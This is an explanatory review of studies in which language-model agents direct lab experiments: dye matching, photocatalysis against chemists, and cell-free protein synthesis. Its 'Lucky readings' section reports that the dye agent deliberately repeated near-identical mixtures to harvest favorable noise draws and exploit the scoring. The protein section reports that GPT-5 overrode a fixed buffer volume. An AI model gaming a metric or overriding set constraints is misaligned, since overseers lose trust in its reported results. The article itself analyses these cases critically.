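In November 2026, researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California and Trilobio, a company that makes laboratory robots, compared a language model with a conventional optimizer on working equipment. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a robot mixed dyes until the mixture absorbed light the same way as a target. The targets were new, so neither program could have looked up the answer. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 needed fewer experiments than Bayesian optimization on all three targets, but part of its lead came from how the researchers set up the comparison.

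### The task and the two programs

Each experiment fills one well of a plastic plate with 250 microlitres, about five drops, of a mixture of four liquids. Because the total is fixed, a program chooses only three of the volumes. An instrument then measures the mixture's absorbance at 400, 600 and 700 nanometres. Absorbance is a logarithmic scale, on which 1 means a tenth of the light passes through and 2 means a hundredth does.

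The score is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference from the target across the three wavelengths. If the target is 0.50, 0.80 and 0.10 and the mixture measures 0.53, 0.76 and 0.10, the error is √((0.0009 + 0.0016 + 0)/3) ≈ 0.029. A mixture matched the target when its error was no larger than the measurement error.

Laboratories have used colour matching as a test problem before. *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (2023), for example, describes a robot that mixes cyan, yellow, magenta and black dyes. Qin and colleagues ran six campaigns, one per method for each of three targets. Each campaign had 48 experiments and took about four hours, without human intervention.

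The conventional optimizer came from BoTorch, an open-source library for Bayesian optimization. It drew its first 12 mixtures at random and chose the other 36 with a Gaussian process, using the library's default kernel and noise model. Its acquisition function was the logarithm of expected improvement. *Unexpected Improvements to Expected Improvement for Bayesian Optimization* (2023) explains that expected improvement is so close to zero in much of a search space that settings become numerically indistinguishable, and that the logarithm restores the differences. To find the highest score, the software started from 32 of 512 candidate points and took up to 200 steps.

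The agent's prompt did not mention dyes. It gave the four volumes and three absorbances neutral names, such as x2 and y1, so the agent could not use most of the prior knowledge that had helped language models in the gene screens. Before each proposal, the agent could write and run Python code, and it had access to a Bayesian optimization library.

### Results, time and cost

The table gives the number of experiments each method needed for a match and the lowest error it had measured by the end of the campaign.

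| Target | Optimizer: experiments to a match | Agent: experiments to a match | Optimizer: lowest error | Agent: lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 0.0055 | 0.0030 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 | 0.0040 | 0.0081 |
| 3 | Not reached in 48 | 11 | 0.029 | 0.010 |

The agent needed 52% fewer experiments than the optimizer on target 1 and 32% fewer on target 2, though the optimizer ended closer to target 2. The two final mixtures for target 2 had similar absorbances at all three wavelengths but visibly different colours. A dye that absorbs mainly around 500 nanometres, for instance, changes the colour a person sees but barely affects these readings. A laboratory that cared about colour would have to measure more wavelengths, whichever program chose the mixtures.

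The agent took an average of 19 seconds to propose a mixture, and the optimizer took 16. The difference hardly matters because the robot and the instrument needed about 4.5 minutes per experiment. Anthropic's charges for the three agent campaigns came to $20.83, or about $7 each. On targets 1 and 2, running 11 fewer experiments saves about 50 minutes of robot time.

Qin and colleagues add that the agent saves programming, because Bayesian optimization requires custom code and somebody to choose its settings. This is true, but the optimizer ran with default settings, which suggests that the extra work was modest. The default settings also mean that the agent was compared with a fairly basic version of the method.

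### Twelve random mixtures

The agent matched targets 1 and 3 within 11 experiments. At that point the optimizer was still choosing mixtures at random rather than using its model, so it could have beaten the agent on those targets only by luck.

The agent also had a starting design, but a shorter one of five mixtures, the same in every campaign. Excluding the starting designs, the optimizer needed 9 experiments on target 1 and 22 on target 2, while the agent needed 5 and 18. This reduces the agent's lead from 11 experiments to 4 on both targets. The comparison is only rough, because an optimizer with less starting data might have needed more experiments afterwards.

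*How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?* (Cheon, Odgers and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off by counting all the experiments needed to find the best setting, including the random starting ones. In a simulated problem with three variables and 1,331 settings, the total averaged about 94 experiments with one random start, 76 with 16 and 81 with 35. An optimizer with too few starts runs its early experiments at the corners of the search space, where its uncertainty is greatest, while extra random starts beyond the best number replace experiments that the model could have chosen better. In a second problem, with four variables, the best number of starts was only about three.

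Twelve starting experiments was therefore a defensible choice, but so were several smaller numbers. Meta's optimization platform Ax starts with five however many variables there are, while a common rule of ten per variable would give 30 here. *BOCoDe* (2026), a collection of engineering test problems, uses one per variable by default and reports that the literature has no consensus on the number. In a similar dye-mixing demonstration, *NIMO Controller* (2026) used four random wells, then seven chosen by Bayesian optimization. When a good agent needs only ten experiments, the number of starting experiments can determine which method finishes first.

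The most direct remedy is to give both programs the same first results. *LABO* (2026) gave plain Bayesian optimization the same starting points as a hybrid whose language model suggests the first experiments. The hybrid still did better, so its lead did not come only from a good start. For the dyes, the optimizer could start with the agent's five mixtures, and in a second set of campaigns the agent could start with the optimizer's 12. A laboratory with no such mixtures to copy can spread the starting points evenly instead of drawing them at random, which saved Cheon and colleagues 1.4 to 2 experiments.

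Unequal starts cannot explain the result for target 3, however. The optimizer had 36 experiments after its random phase and still missed, which makes this campaign the best evidence for the agent. The optimizer may have missed because it used less information from each well. Standard expected improvement ranks mixtures by a single number. If one mixture reads 0.05 too high at every wavelength and another reads 0.05 too low, both have an error of 0.05. A Gaussian process fitted only to errors would rate them equally, whereas the three absorbances show that the first needs less dye and the second needs more. The agent fitted its curves to the absorbances. A fair baseline would also use them, fitting one Gaussian process per wavelength and computing the error from their predictions.

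### One run per target

Qin and colleagues ran each method once per target. If the two methods were equally good, the agent would win on all three targets by chance one time in eight, and one method or the other would do so one time in four. Five wins out of five would be more convincing, since the agent would achieve that by chance only one time in 32.

Repeated runs on the same target would also show how much each method's results vary. A different random start could have made the optimizer faster or slower, and an agent's proposals can change between runs, as the Liverpool experiment in the next section shows. Five runs per method and target would mean 30 campaigns, which would take about 120 hours of robot time and cost roughly $105 in language model charges. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a more confident conclusion may require further experiments.

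Even a matched comparison can fail to show which method is better. *FGSS-BO* compared its hybrid with other methods in six paired runs, giving each method the same ten starting observations and a budget of 20 further experiments. On a task of growing retinal cells, the hybrid's best result averaged 0.020 higher than that of a Gaussian process with expected improvement, but the uncertainty interval for the difference included zero. The hybrid's average performance over the whole search was 0.135 higher, and the interval for that difference was above zero.

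### How the agent searched

In all three campaigns, the agent first mixed equal parts of the four liquids, 62.5 microlitres each, then filled four more wells with one pure liquid each. This is an efficient opening if a mixture's absorbance is the average of its ingredients' absorbances, weighted by volume. For example, if one pure liquid has an absorbance of 1.0 at some wavelength and another has 0.2, a half-and-half mixture should have 0.6. The four pure readings would then predict every other mixture. The three target absorbances and the fixed total volume give four equations for the four unknown volumes, so the sixth mixture could already match the target. The equal mixture tests whether absorbances do average this way.

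On target 3, one absorbance levelled off at high dye concentrations, and the agent's first linear model missed the target. The agent then tried small amounts of two of the liquids and fitted Hill and Michaelis–Menten curves, two formulas from biochemistry for quantities that rise and then flatten out. It searched one of the fitted curves for the mixture with the lowest predicted error and found a match by the eleventh experiment. The agent ran Python 12 times on target 1, 13 on target 2 and 33 on target 3. It never used the Bayesian optimization library.

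The agent thus built its own surrogate models, simpler than a Gaussian process. A line or a Hill curve has only a few parameters, so a handful of wells can determine it, and a reading at one extreme helps predict the whole range. In a Gaussian process with a standard kernel, a reading mostly improves predictions for similar mixtures. The simpler model works better when its formula roughly fits, as it does for dyes. In a reaction where ingredients interfere with one another, the agent might pick the wrong formula and search in the wrong place.

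Other language models have done poorly on problems without meaningful names. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B 30 evaluations to minimize the Rosenbrock function, a standard mathematical test, and told it nothing about the function. The model searched erratically, converged slowly, and failed to make the fine numerical adjustments the problem needed. The language models in *Prior Knowledge or Search?* covered less of the search space than any competing method, and stayed close to good results even when prompted to act as Bayesian optimizers. Claude Opus 5 may have done better because it is a stronger model, because it could leave the arithmetic to Python, or because dye mixing is easier.

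### Lucky readings

An instrument's readings vary slightly even when the mixture stays the same. Once a mixture is close enough to the target, this variation causes most of the remaining error, and changing the recipe hardly helps. Researchers call this level the noise floor. When the agent concluded that it had reached the noise floor, it began to repeat nearly identical mixtures to get a better score from what Qin and colleagues call "favorable noise draws". On target 3, it also ran simulations to work out how best to exploit them.

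The best of many readings is misleading because each extra reading gives a mixture another chance to look closer to the target than it is. For example, at one wavelength with a target absorbance of 1.000, mixture A might have a true absorbance of 1.010 and five readings of 1.014, 1.004, 1.010, 1.017 and 1.005. The second reading makes A's error look like 0.004, when it is really 0.010. Mixture B has a true absorbance of 1.006 and only one reading, also 1.006, so its error is 0.006. A program that keeps the best single reading prefers A, although B is closer to the target.

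More repeats make the problem worse. If the noise follows a bell curve, the lowest of five readings is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the true value, the lowest of ten is 1.5 below, and the lowest of 20 is 1.9 below. But more repeats make a mean more reliable, because its standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. The mean of A's five readings is 1.010, its true absorbance. A laboratory should therefore measure each finalist equally often, in fresh wells, and compare the means. It should exclude the readings that made a mixture a finalist, because luck may have helped to select it. Averaging the absorbances before computing the error also helps, because high and low readings then cancel.

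Even with five readings each, the means would put A and B in the wrong order about one time in ten if the instrument's standard deviation were 0.005.

The repeats had little effect on the agent's main results, since most came after it had matched the target. On target 1, for example, it had a match by experiment 10 and reached its lowest error at experiment 20. The last 28 experiments took about two hours of robot time and brought no improvement. But a single lucky reading could turn a near miss into a match, for either the agent or the optimizer. Qin and colleagues tracked the lowest error measured so far, which repeated measurements can reduce by chance, so the agent was exploiting a weakness in the scoring. Ordinary code could fix this by accepting a match only after several fresh wells confirm it, and then ending the campaign.

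Noise can also mislead a conventional optimizer. Ordinary expected improvement uses a best result that BoTorch's documentation describes as "assumed noiseless". In the earlier example, the best yield was 60%, and settings A and B had expected improvements of 2.2 and 3.8. If noise had raised the measured best yield to 63%, A's score would fall to 0.4 and B's only to 2.8. The optimizer would undervalue small, likely gains because of one faulty reading.

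*Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (Letham, Karrer and colleagues, 2017) introduced a version that avoids this assumption. The method simulates many plausible sets of true values for the past experiments, computes the expected improvement for each set, and averages the results. BoTorch includes it, and a fair baseline for a noisy instrument would use it. Letham and colleagues also treat choosing a winner as a separate step, in which a program typically picks the tested setting with the best predicted mean rather than the best raw reading.

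### A harmless test problem

Qin and colleagues chose dyes because mistakes have no serious consequences. Every mixture in the search space is harmless, and every well costs about the same. Researchers can test new hardware and decision methods, and let an unproven agent run unattended for hours, without risking valuable material or anyone's safety.

For the same reasons, the study cannot show whether either program would avoid a dangerous experiment. The agent began by taking each liquid to its maximum, which is informative for dyes but could be the worst way to begin with a reaction that gives off heat. Bayesian optimization would not necessarily be safer, since Cheon and colleagues observed it visiting the corners early. The agent also didn't have to decide whether an experiment was worth running, because it had 48 wells to use whether or not it needed them. If each well had held a scarce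 protein, 28 experiments without improvement would have been a serious waste.

The agent also controlled only one of the five decisions in a campaign, the choice of the next experiment. It supplied four volumes, and separate software operated the robot. Qin and colleagues plan to let the agent write the robot's workflows too, and to move on to problems such as reaction conditions, where a bad choice could have worse consequences than a spoiled well of dye.

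## The Liverpool catalysis experiment: two language model runs against a team of chemists

In July 2026, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues at the University of Liverpool published a preprint, *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, comparing OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with a team of four chemists on a live reaction. The team had 160 experiments, as did each of two runs of the model. The chemists found the most active catalyst, but the better model run came within about 7% of its activity. The model needed roughly an hour of reasoning, compared with almost 35 hours for the chemists.

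### Twenty-five ingredients

The reaction uses light to release hydrogen from water, as did the one that Burger and colleagues studied with a mobile robot in 2020. A solid particle absorbs the light and frees an electron. Platinum helps the electron turn hydrogen ions into gas, and a sacrificial agent, such as ascorbic acid (vitamin C), gives up an electron to replace the one the particle lost.

The search space had 25 ingredients: four light-absorbing nanoscale covalent organic frameworks (nanoCOFs), 12 inorganic powders, a platinum salt, three sacrificial agents, three additives that keep particles dispersed, an acid and a base. A recipe could contain up to ten ingredients, with at most 5 mL of liquid in steps of 0.25 mL and at most 10 mg of powder. The liquids alone allow hundreds of millions of recipes. A mobile robot carried batches of 16 vials between stations that dispensed the ingredients,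 replaced the air with nitrogen, shone light on the vials and measured the hydrogen produced.

GPT-5.1 proposed each batch directly, without a conventional optimizer. It could search the web and run code, and it had ten attached documents, including a 2024 paper on nanoCOFs and the group's own measurements of its particles.

| Phase | Batches | Who chose the recipes | Experiments | Time under the light |
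|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–20 | GPT-5.1 | 320 | 60 minutes |
| 2 | 21–23 | GPT-5.1 | 48 | 15 minutes |
| 3, chemists | 24–33 | Four chemists | 160 | 15 minutes |
| 3, first model run | 24–33 | GPT-5.1 | 160, plus 64 when the group reran the last four batches | 15 minutes |
| 3, second model run | 24–33 | GPT-5.1 | 160 | 15 minutes |

The group shortened the lighting time because the hydrogen detector had become unreliable above about 60 micromoles per hour. A chemist could see the fault because the peaks on the instrument's trace split in two, but GPT-5.1 received only the area under each peak. With an hour of light, the detector could not have ranked the final winners, which all produced more than 100 micromoles per hour. The model spent phase 2 remeasuring the leading recipes with the shorter lighting time. All the competitors in phase 3 then started from the same 368 results.

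### The chemists' lead

To guard against lucky readings, the group measured each winning recipe 15 times.

| | Chemists | First model run | Second model run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hydrogen from the best recipe (micromoles per hour) | 126 | 117 | 103 |
| Standard deviation | 8 | 17 | 15 |
| Different recipes tried in phase 3 | 88 | 75 | 64 |

The chemists' recipe was the most active and the most consistent. But its lead of 9 over the first model run is uncertain by about 10 either way, so those two recipes could be equally good. Its lead of 23 over the second run is far too large to be measurement noise. The two model runs differed by 14, more than the gap between the better run and the chemists.

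The best recipe from Phase 1 averaged 93 in a separate set of five repeats. Relative to that average, the chemists improved the catalyst by 35%, the first model run improved it by 26%, and the second improved it by 11%.

The chemists logged 34.65 person-hours of reading, discussion and planning between 23 March and 10 April 2026, or about 13 minutes per experiment. Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *La Agente Óptima*, put the model's reasoning time at about one hour, with twice the experimental throughput. The chemists spent 18 of their hours studying the earlier results and planning before they had any data of their own, so a second campaign on the same reaction would probably take them less time. The model's one hour excludes the time people spent preparing its documents, reading its logs and restarting it.

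### How each side searched

By the end of phase 1, GPT-5.1 had found that SDS, a common detergent, worked well with one of the four light absorbers, nanoCOF2. The chemists first hypothesized that SDS might also help the other three. They planned all of their first 96 experiments before seeing any results. Besides testing SDS, they mixed the nanoCOFs in pairs, tried the sacrificial agent cysteine with a base because that pairing had worked in earlier research, and put inorganic powders in half of the vials. They included no powders in their plans for later batches, so those 48 experiments apparently produced nothing worth pursuing.

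The other half succeeded. From the seventh batch on, the chemists concentrated on nanoCOF4, alone or mixed with nanoCOF2, and raised the amount of platinum solution to as much as 2.5 mL. They then used their whole last batch to remeasure three finalists, all based on nanoCOF4, with 1.5 to 2.0 mL of platinum solution. They had revised their plan only four times, while GPT-5.1 could change its plan before each of its ten batches.

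GPT-5.1 mostly kept to nanoCOF2, although its instructions called for substantial improvements "rather than optimising too narrowly around the current maximum". Yeow and colleagues went back to the saved state before batch 24 and requested that batch 20 times, which gave 320 proposed recipes. Of these, 194 used the same four ingredients: nanoCOF2, ascorbic acid, platinum and SDS. Only two used the chemists' winning combination, which had nanoCOF4 in place of nanoCOF2.

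Some of the repetition was deliberate, since the model had a standing instruction to expect noisy results and include repeats. The chemists repeated recipes too, and their 88 distinct recipes were only modestly more than the first run's 75. The two sides differed more clearly in their choice of ingredients. The group could have widened a conventional optimizer's search by giving more weight to uncertainty, but with GPT-5.1 it had to rely on a sentence in a prompt, which had little visible effect.

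Neither side could try a detergent outside the list of 25 ingredients. After the campaign, the chemists replaced SDS with ammonium lauryl sulfate in phase 1's best recipe, and the average rose from 93 to 108. This gain was slightly larger than the second model run's gain over 160 experiments. The chemists had the idea partly because they had seen the mixtures change. With SDS, the particles grow from tens of nanometres to several micrometres across. GPT-5.1 received no information about how the vials looked.

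### Silent reasoning errors

A silent reasoning error is a mistake in a language model's arithmetic, memory or reading of the data that still leads to a valid proposal. The explanation sounds plausible and the recipe obeys every limit, so the robot carries it out and no software reports a fault. Yeow and colleagues found such errors by comparing GPT-5.1's summaries and proposals with the recorded results.

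| When | The error | Cost if nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Before batch 1 | The model counted the whole weight of the platinum salt as platinum, although platinum makes up only about 40% of it | Every recipe contains less platinum than intended |
| Batch 13 | The model proposed batch 12 again, unchanged | 16 experiments without a new recipe |
| Batch 15 | The model described the results around the best recipe as nearly flat, although halving the SDS had cut the hydrogen by almost half | More vials with too little SDS, and false confidence that the recipe tolerates dosing errors |
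| Batch 29, first run | The model took phase 1's best recipe, with 0.5 mL of platinum solution, for the current best, which had 1.25 mL | The remaining four batches, or 40% of the budget, start from the wrong recipe |
| Batch 31, first run | The model counted three remaining batches when there were two | The model may save an important test for a batch that never comes |

Before the first experiment, the model confused the mass of the platinum salt with the mass of the platinum in it. Half a millilitre of the solution contains 0.0036 mg of the salt but only about 0.0014 mg of platinum, so a program that makes this mistake adds only two-fifths of the solution needed to reach a published platinum loading. The model made the same mistake in most of the repeated first batches in which it attempted the calculation. This may help explain why it used less platinum than the chemists, although it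 could have corrected for the error by adding more platinum when the results favoured it.

Most of the other errors concerned the model's record of its own campaign. Yeow and colleagues attribute several to failures of the tool that ran the model's code, and the later ones also to the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once. Better software could prevent some of these errors by counting the remaining batches and supplying the best recipe from the database. It could also flag a batch identical to the previous one, but the Liverpool software allowed duplicates because repeats help measure noise.

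Möller and colleagues write that only human inspection caught the silent errors. This is largely right, though GPT-5.1 corrected its claim about SDS within four batches, by batch 19. The error at batch 29 persisted until people intervened. The group restored the campaign to an earlier state, gave the model a new prompt, and reran batches 30 to 33. Two of the four new batches again used the old amount of platinum. The original ending and the rerun produced the same best recipe, so the intervention's 64 experiments brought no measurable gain, though it is unknown what four batches without the error would have found.

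In the second run, the model's analysis failed at batches 28, 31, 32 and 33, and people had to restart each of those batches.

### Repeating a batch 20 times

To measure how much GPT-5.1's proposals vary, Yeow and colleagues requested the same batch 20 times in three situations: batch 1 without the attached documents, batch 1 with them, and batch 24 with the documents and the results of the first 23 batches. They treated each recipe as a point in a space with one dimension per ingredient, averaged the 16 recipes in each batch, and measured the distances between these averages. The robot did not run any of these repeated proposals.

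| Batch requested | Documents | Earlier results | Average distance between repeats | Recipes with nanoCOF2, ascorbic acid, platinum and SDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | 0.28 | 1 of 320 |
| 1 | Ten | None | 0.18 | 2 of 320 |
| 24 | Ten | 23 batches | 0.07 | 194 of 320 |

The model's proposals became more alike as it received more information. In all three situations, the batches that the robot actually ran were typical of the repeats.

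The last column is also relevant to Gupta and colleagues' question of whether language models learn from their experiments. GPT-5.1 almost never proposed the four-ingredient combination at the start, even with the documents, but proposed it in all 20 repeats once it had the results. Prior knowledge alone cannot explain that change, so the model did learn from its experiments, although it then stayed too close to what it had learned.

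With the documents attached, 14 of the 20 repeats included SDS in at least one recipe in the first batch, compared with four without them. The model used the 2024 nanoCOF paper every time it was attached, but found it by web search in only a quarter of the repeats without documents. In half of those repeats it found a different paper, which reported that SDS was strongly harmful in a similar system. Without the nanoCOF paper, the model also tried to use amounts of nanoCOF suited to a bulkier form of the material.

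The documents also narrowed the search. The Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different recipes a set contains, fell from 9.3 to 5.8 across the 320 proposals. The narrowing helped because SDS mattered, but a misleading paper could narrow the search just as much. At Liverpool people chose the documents, and whoever chooses them influences which experiments the laboratory runs.

### Three kinds of instability

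A laboratory that calls a language model unstable may mean one of three things, and each needs a different test.

The 20 repeats measured proposal variation, which is the difference between replies when the model, prompt, documents and results stay the same. A laboratory that can run only one campaign can still do this test, because asking for a batch uses no chemicals or robot time. At Liverpool, six of the 20 first batches with documents did not contain the detergent SDS, so a laboratory that took the first reply it received would have had a 30% chance of starting without it. If the laboratory had asked several times, it could have seen that SDS was a common suggestion and made sure to include it.

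However, replies can agree and still be wrong. By batch 24 the proposals hardly varied, yet nearly all of them omitted the winning combination. Asking 20 times reveals chance differences between replies, but not a preference or an arithmetic mistake that recurs in every reply.

Run variation is the difference in final outcomes between whole campaigns that start from the same state and each follow their own results. A small difference in one batch produces different data, which can change the next batch, and so on. The two Liverpool runs ended at 117 and 103, improvements of 26% and 11%. A laboratory that had done only one of these runs could not have known from the result whether it had been lucky.

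Two runs give only a rough idea of how much runs vary. Their prompts and interventions also differed somewhat, so chance may not explain the whole gap. But they shared their first 23 batches, and runs that were separate from the start could have differed more. A laboratory with one campaign cannot measure this variation without a simulation or recorded data to practise on. It can limit the effect of a bad run by saving the state after every batch, as the Liverpool team did, so that people can restart from the point before the run went wrong. It should also reserve some experiments for remeasuring the best recipe, which shows whether that recipe works, but not whether another run would have found a better one.

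The Liverpool experiment used only GPT-5.1, so it does not measure version variation, the difference in results when only the model changes. An earlier study by the same group, *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* (Cissé, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), compared five models on a ten-variable hydrogen problem and a simulated game of pétanque. OpenAI's o3 did best, ahead of the newer GPT-5. A newer version is therefore not necessarily better for a given laboratory, and a successful rehearsal with one model is little evidence of how its successor will perform. A laboratory with one campaign should keep the same version throughout. If the vendor withdraws it midway, repeating the last batch request several times on the new version would at least show whether the strategy has changed.

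### Do the results support the title?

In one respect, this campaign gives good support to the claim that language models do not replace chemists. People discovered the faulty detector, restarted the model when its analysis failed, and noticed when it lost track of its best recipe. Without them, the campaign would have continued with readings that could not be used to rank the best catalysts.

The evidence that chemists choose better experiments is weaker. It comes from one reaction, with two model runs and one run by a team of chemists. Nobody measured how much the chemists' results would vary if they repeated the run or if four other chemists did it. The chemists also co-wrote the study, so they knew the purpose of the comparison and had unusual expertise in this reaction.

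The chemists also had the model's 368 experiments and its logs, and they built their winning recipe on its finding about SDS. Phase 3 therefore compared chemists who continued the model's work with a model that continued its own. The result suggests that a fresh look by experts helps after a model has settled on a recipe, but not that the chemists would have got further without the model's work. A third group of runs, with a conventional optimizer starting from the same 368 results, would have shown whether the model's narrow search was worse than the optimizer's.

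The time saved counts in the model's favour. The chemists spent about 34 more hours to gain between 8% and 22% in activity. That gain is well worth the extra time for a catalyst that a company will use for years. For a routine screen, or for a robot that would otherwise stand idle overnight, a laboratory might reasonably prefer the model's result. It would still need somebody to check the model's summaries, and the single hour does not include that time.

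A later experiment on a different reaction found a similar trade-off. Möller and colleagues built an agent, ÓPTIMA, that uses a newer model, GPT-5.5, to set up and supervise Bayesian optimization. A separate program runs the loop and records the results outside the model, which guards against errors like the one at batch 29. In a flow-chemistry campaign, where pumps push reagents through a narrow reactor, the agent reached a yield of 58.8% after 23 experiments. A campaign directed by people, also using Bayesian optimization, reached 63.9% by the time it had used the same materials budget, and 70.9% after 50 experiments. The agent's campaign cost 13% less overall, including $109.55 in model charges, and used less than half the starting material.

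ÓPTIMA also needed people, and its operators sent it 69 messages over five days. When the first experiment returned a yield of zero, an operator asked it to investigate. The agent retrieved the raw spectrum and found no product peak, which was evidence that the yield really was zero. GPT-5.1 could not have made this kind of check at Liverpool because it received only the peak areas.

Neither study compared chemists and a language model working together with either one alone. Bassen, Stiles and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery*. They test recipes from both people and language models in the laboratory, then return the results to both to study the effects of collaboration.

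## Campaigns a language model directs: protein synthesis in a cloud laboratory and NMR commissioning

At Liverpool, GPT-5.1 had 160 experiments per run and used most of them on variations of one recipe. Two other campaigns published in 2026 are stronger evidence for letting a language model direct laboratory work. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed tens of thousands of recipes for making protein in a robotic laboratory and brought the cost below the lowest published figure. At the University of Maryland, an agent calibrated a sensitive instrument without supervision in about three hours, then spent most of a day improving its precision. In both campaigns, a mistake usually wasted only a little material or a few minutes.

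### Six rounds of protein recipes

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. Researchers break open bacteria to obtain lysate, a liquid containing the cells' protein-making machinery, then add DNA for the protein they want, salts, amino acids and an energy source. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, looked for the cheapest way to make one fluorescent protein, whose glow shows how much has formed. GPT-5 designed the recipes, and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran them in its cloud laboratory in Boston, a set of robots that software controls remotely. Each plate held 78 recipes, each repeated in four 20-microlitre wells, along with controls and samples of known concentration.

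The measure of success was the cost per gram of protein, which is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields. Olsen and colleagues set the previous record of $698 per gram in 2025, with a mixture that cost $1,676 per litre and yielded 2.4 grams. GPT-5's best recipe cost $422 per gram, 40% less, and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

| Round | Plates | Recipes | What was new |
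|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 began with no results or example recipes |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | GPT-5 used the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Some of the ingredients that GPT-5 had requested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Better lysate and DNA, internet access, analysis software, more data, and the paper by Olsen and colleagues |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Little change from round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | A grading scheme, written by experts, for choosing among GPT-5's designs |

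Smith and colleagues report a total of 480 plates and 29,527 recipes for the six rounds, although the recipes in the individual rounds add up to 28,008. For the full six months of work, they report more than 580 plates, 36,000 recipes and almost 150,000 data points.

In its laboratory notes, GPT-5 pointed out early in the campaign that four copies of the same recipe often gave very different yields, with standard deviations above 40% of the mean. Ginkgo's staff diluted some stock solutions and reformulated others so that the robots could dispense them accurately, and the typical standard deviation fell to 17% of the mean. GPT-5 also proposed more than 20 new ingredients, several of which ended up in the best recipes. These included cheaper building blocks for RNA, which it suggested before it received the paper in which Olsen and colleagues had used them. A conventional optimizer could not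 have proposed new ingredients, because it can only vary those on its list.

### Checks on each plate, and what people did

Before a plate ran, ordinary code checked its layout, controls, number of repeats, ingredient availability and volumes. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as needed because some failed these checks.

Two flawed plates still passed validation. In one, GPT-5 overrode the fixed volume of a buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the wells received more than 20 microlitres. The team added a rule against this. In the other, GPT-5's code divided by the wrong number when converting nanolitres to microlitres, so each well contained only glucose and ribose and produced no protein. Two plates in 480 is an error rate of 0.4%, but this rate counts only fundamental design flaws that people discovered afterwards. The validation checks could not determine whether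 a valid recipe was worth testing.

People did much of the other work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot protocols, prepared the lysate and stock solutions, and loaded and unloaded the machines. They also bought the new ingredients and retested leading recipes by hand in small tubes. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists human oversight of protocol improvements and reagent handling among the limitations.

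### How much of the saving came from GPT-5?

At 3.04 grams of protein per litre and $422 per gram, a litre of the new mixture cost about $1,280, roughly $390 less than the old one. Only about $65 of that saving came from the reagents (everything except the lysate and DNA), whose cost fell from about $144 to $79 per litre, or from $60 to $26 per gram of protein. The other $330 or so came from using less lysate and DNA, which made up over 90% of the old recipe's cost. The new recipe was 25% lysate instead of 30%, and its DNA concentration was 5 nanomolar instead of 8.7. Ginkgo's standard reaction fixed both amounts, so GPT-5 did not choose the reductions that saved the most per litre.

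GPT-5 could still be credited with recipes that made more protein with less lysate and DNA, but the lysate itself had also improved. Smith and colleagues took the baseline from published figures. Running the old recipe with Ginkgo's new lysate would have shown how much of the higher yield came from GPT-5's choice of reagents. The sharp improvement in round 3 is equally hard to attribute, because the lysate, the DNA, the software tools, the data and the reading material all changed at about the same time.

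Yields in the plates also predicted yields in the tubes imperfectly. The cheapest recipe set the record in 2-millilitre tubes, where more oxygen reaches the mixture. It yielded 3.04 grams per litre there but only 0.29 in the 384-well plates that GPT-5 mostly worked with, barely above the old recipe's estimated 0.25. Another recipe, at $430 per gram, did equally well in tubes and yielded 0.72 in plates, though with a standard deviation of 0.38. This second recipe would be the better choice for a laboratory that planned to use plates.

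OpenAI notes that the results cover one protein and one cell-free system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the leading recipes on twelve other proteins, six formed in amounts visible with a standard laboratory stain. All the authors were current or former employees of the two companies, which also funded the work.

### No conventional optimizer for comparison

Smith and colleagues do not report running a conventional optimizer on the same recipes. Their work therefore shows that a language model can direct a large campaign to a useful result, but not that it did so better or more cheaply than Bayesian optimization would have.

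The gap is more serious because the campaign was so large. By the formula used earlier for reaction data, 29,527 random recipes would have a 95% chance of including at least one very good recipe even if only one in 10,000 were that good. A conventional optimizer would also have had 7,502 results to learn from after round 0, far more than in any of the chemistry comparisons so far, which should have suited it. Other researchers had already used machine learning to improve cell-free synthesis, so a baseline was available.

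A fair test would split each round's plates between GPT-5, an optimizer and random choice, with the same lysate and ingredients. In a round of 48 plates, each method would get 16, enough for 1,248 recipes. The optimizer should also get the ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. The test would then separate the choice of what belongs in the search space from the choice of which recipe to try next, two decisions that the campaign combined.

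Smith and colleagues varied how they chose among GPT-5's valid designs. In the first three rounds, a second language model scored the designs in the role of a senior scientist. In rounds 3 and 4, the team chose at random. Costs kept falling under random selection, and the top recipes came from both high- and low-scoring designs, so the team could not establish that the scoring helped.

The campaign's explanations need the same caution. In round 5, recipes with spermidine, a cheap additive, had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without. But GPT-5 chose which recipes received spermidine and may have added it mainly to recipes that were already promising. To isolate the additive's effect, a laboratory would run pairs of recipes that differ only in whether they contain spermidine. Smith and colleagues call the spermidine result and similar observations plausible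 but say they need validation.

### Commissioning an NMR spectrometer

Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) reveals what a sample contains from the frequencies at which its atomic nuclei respond in a magnetic field. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrometer that detects the signal with a diamond containing defects that glow more or less brightly depending on the surrounding magnetic field. The sample was less than a nanolitre of water with a dissolved additive that strengthens the signal.

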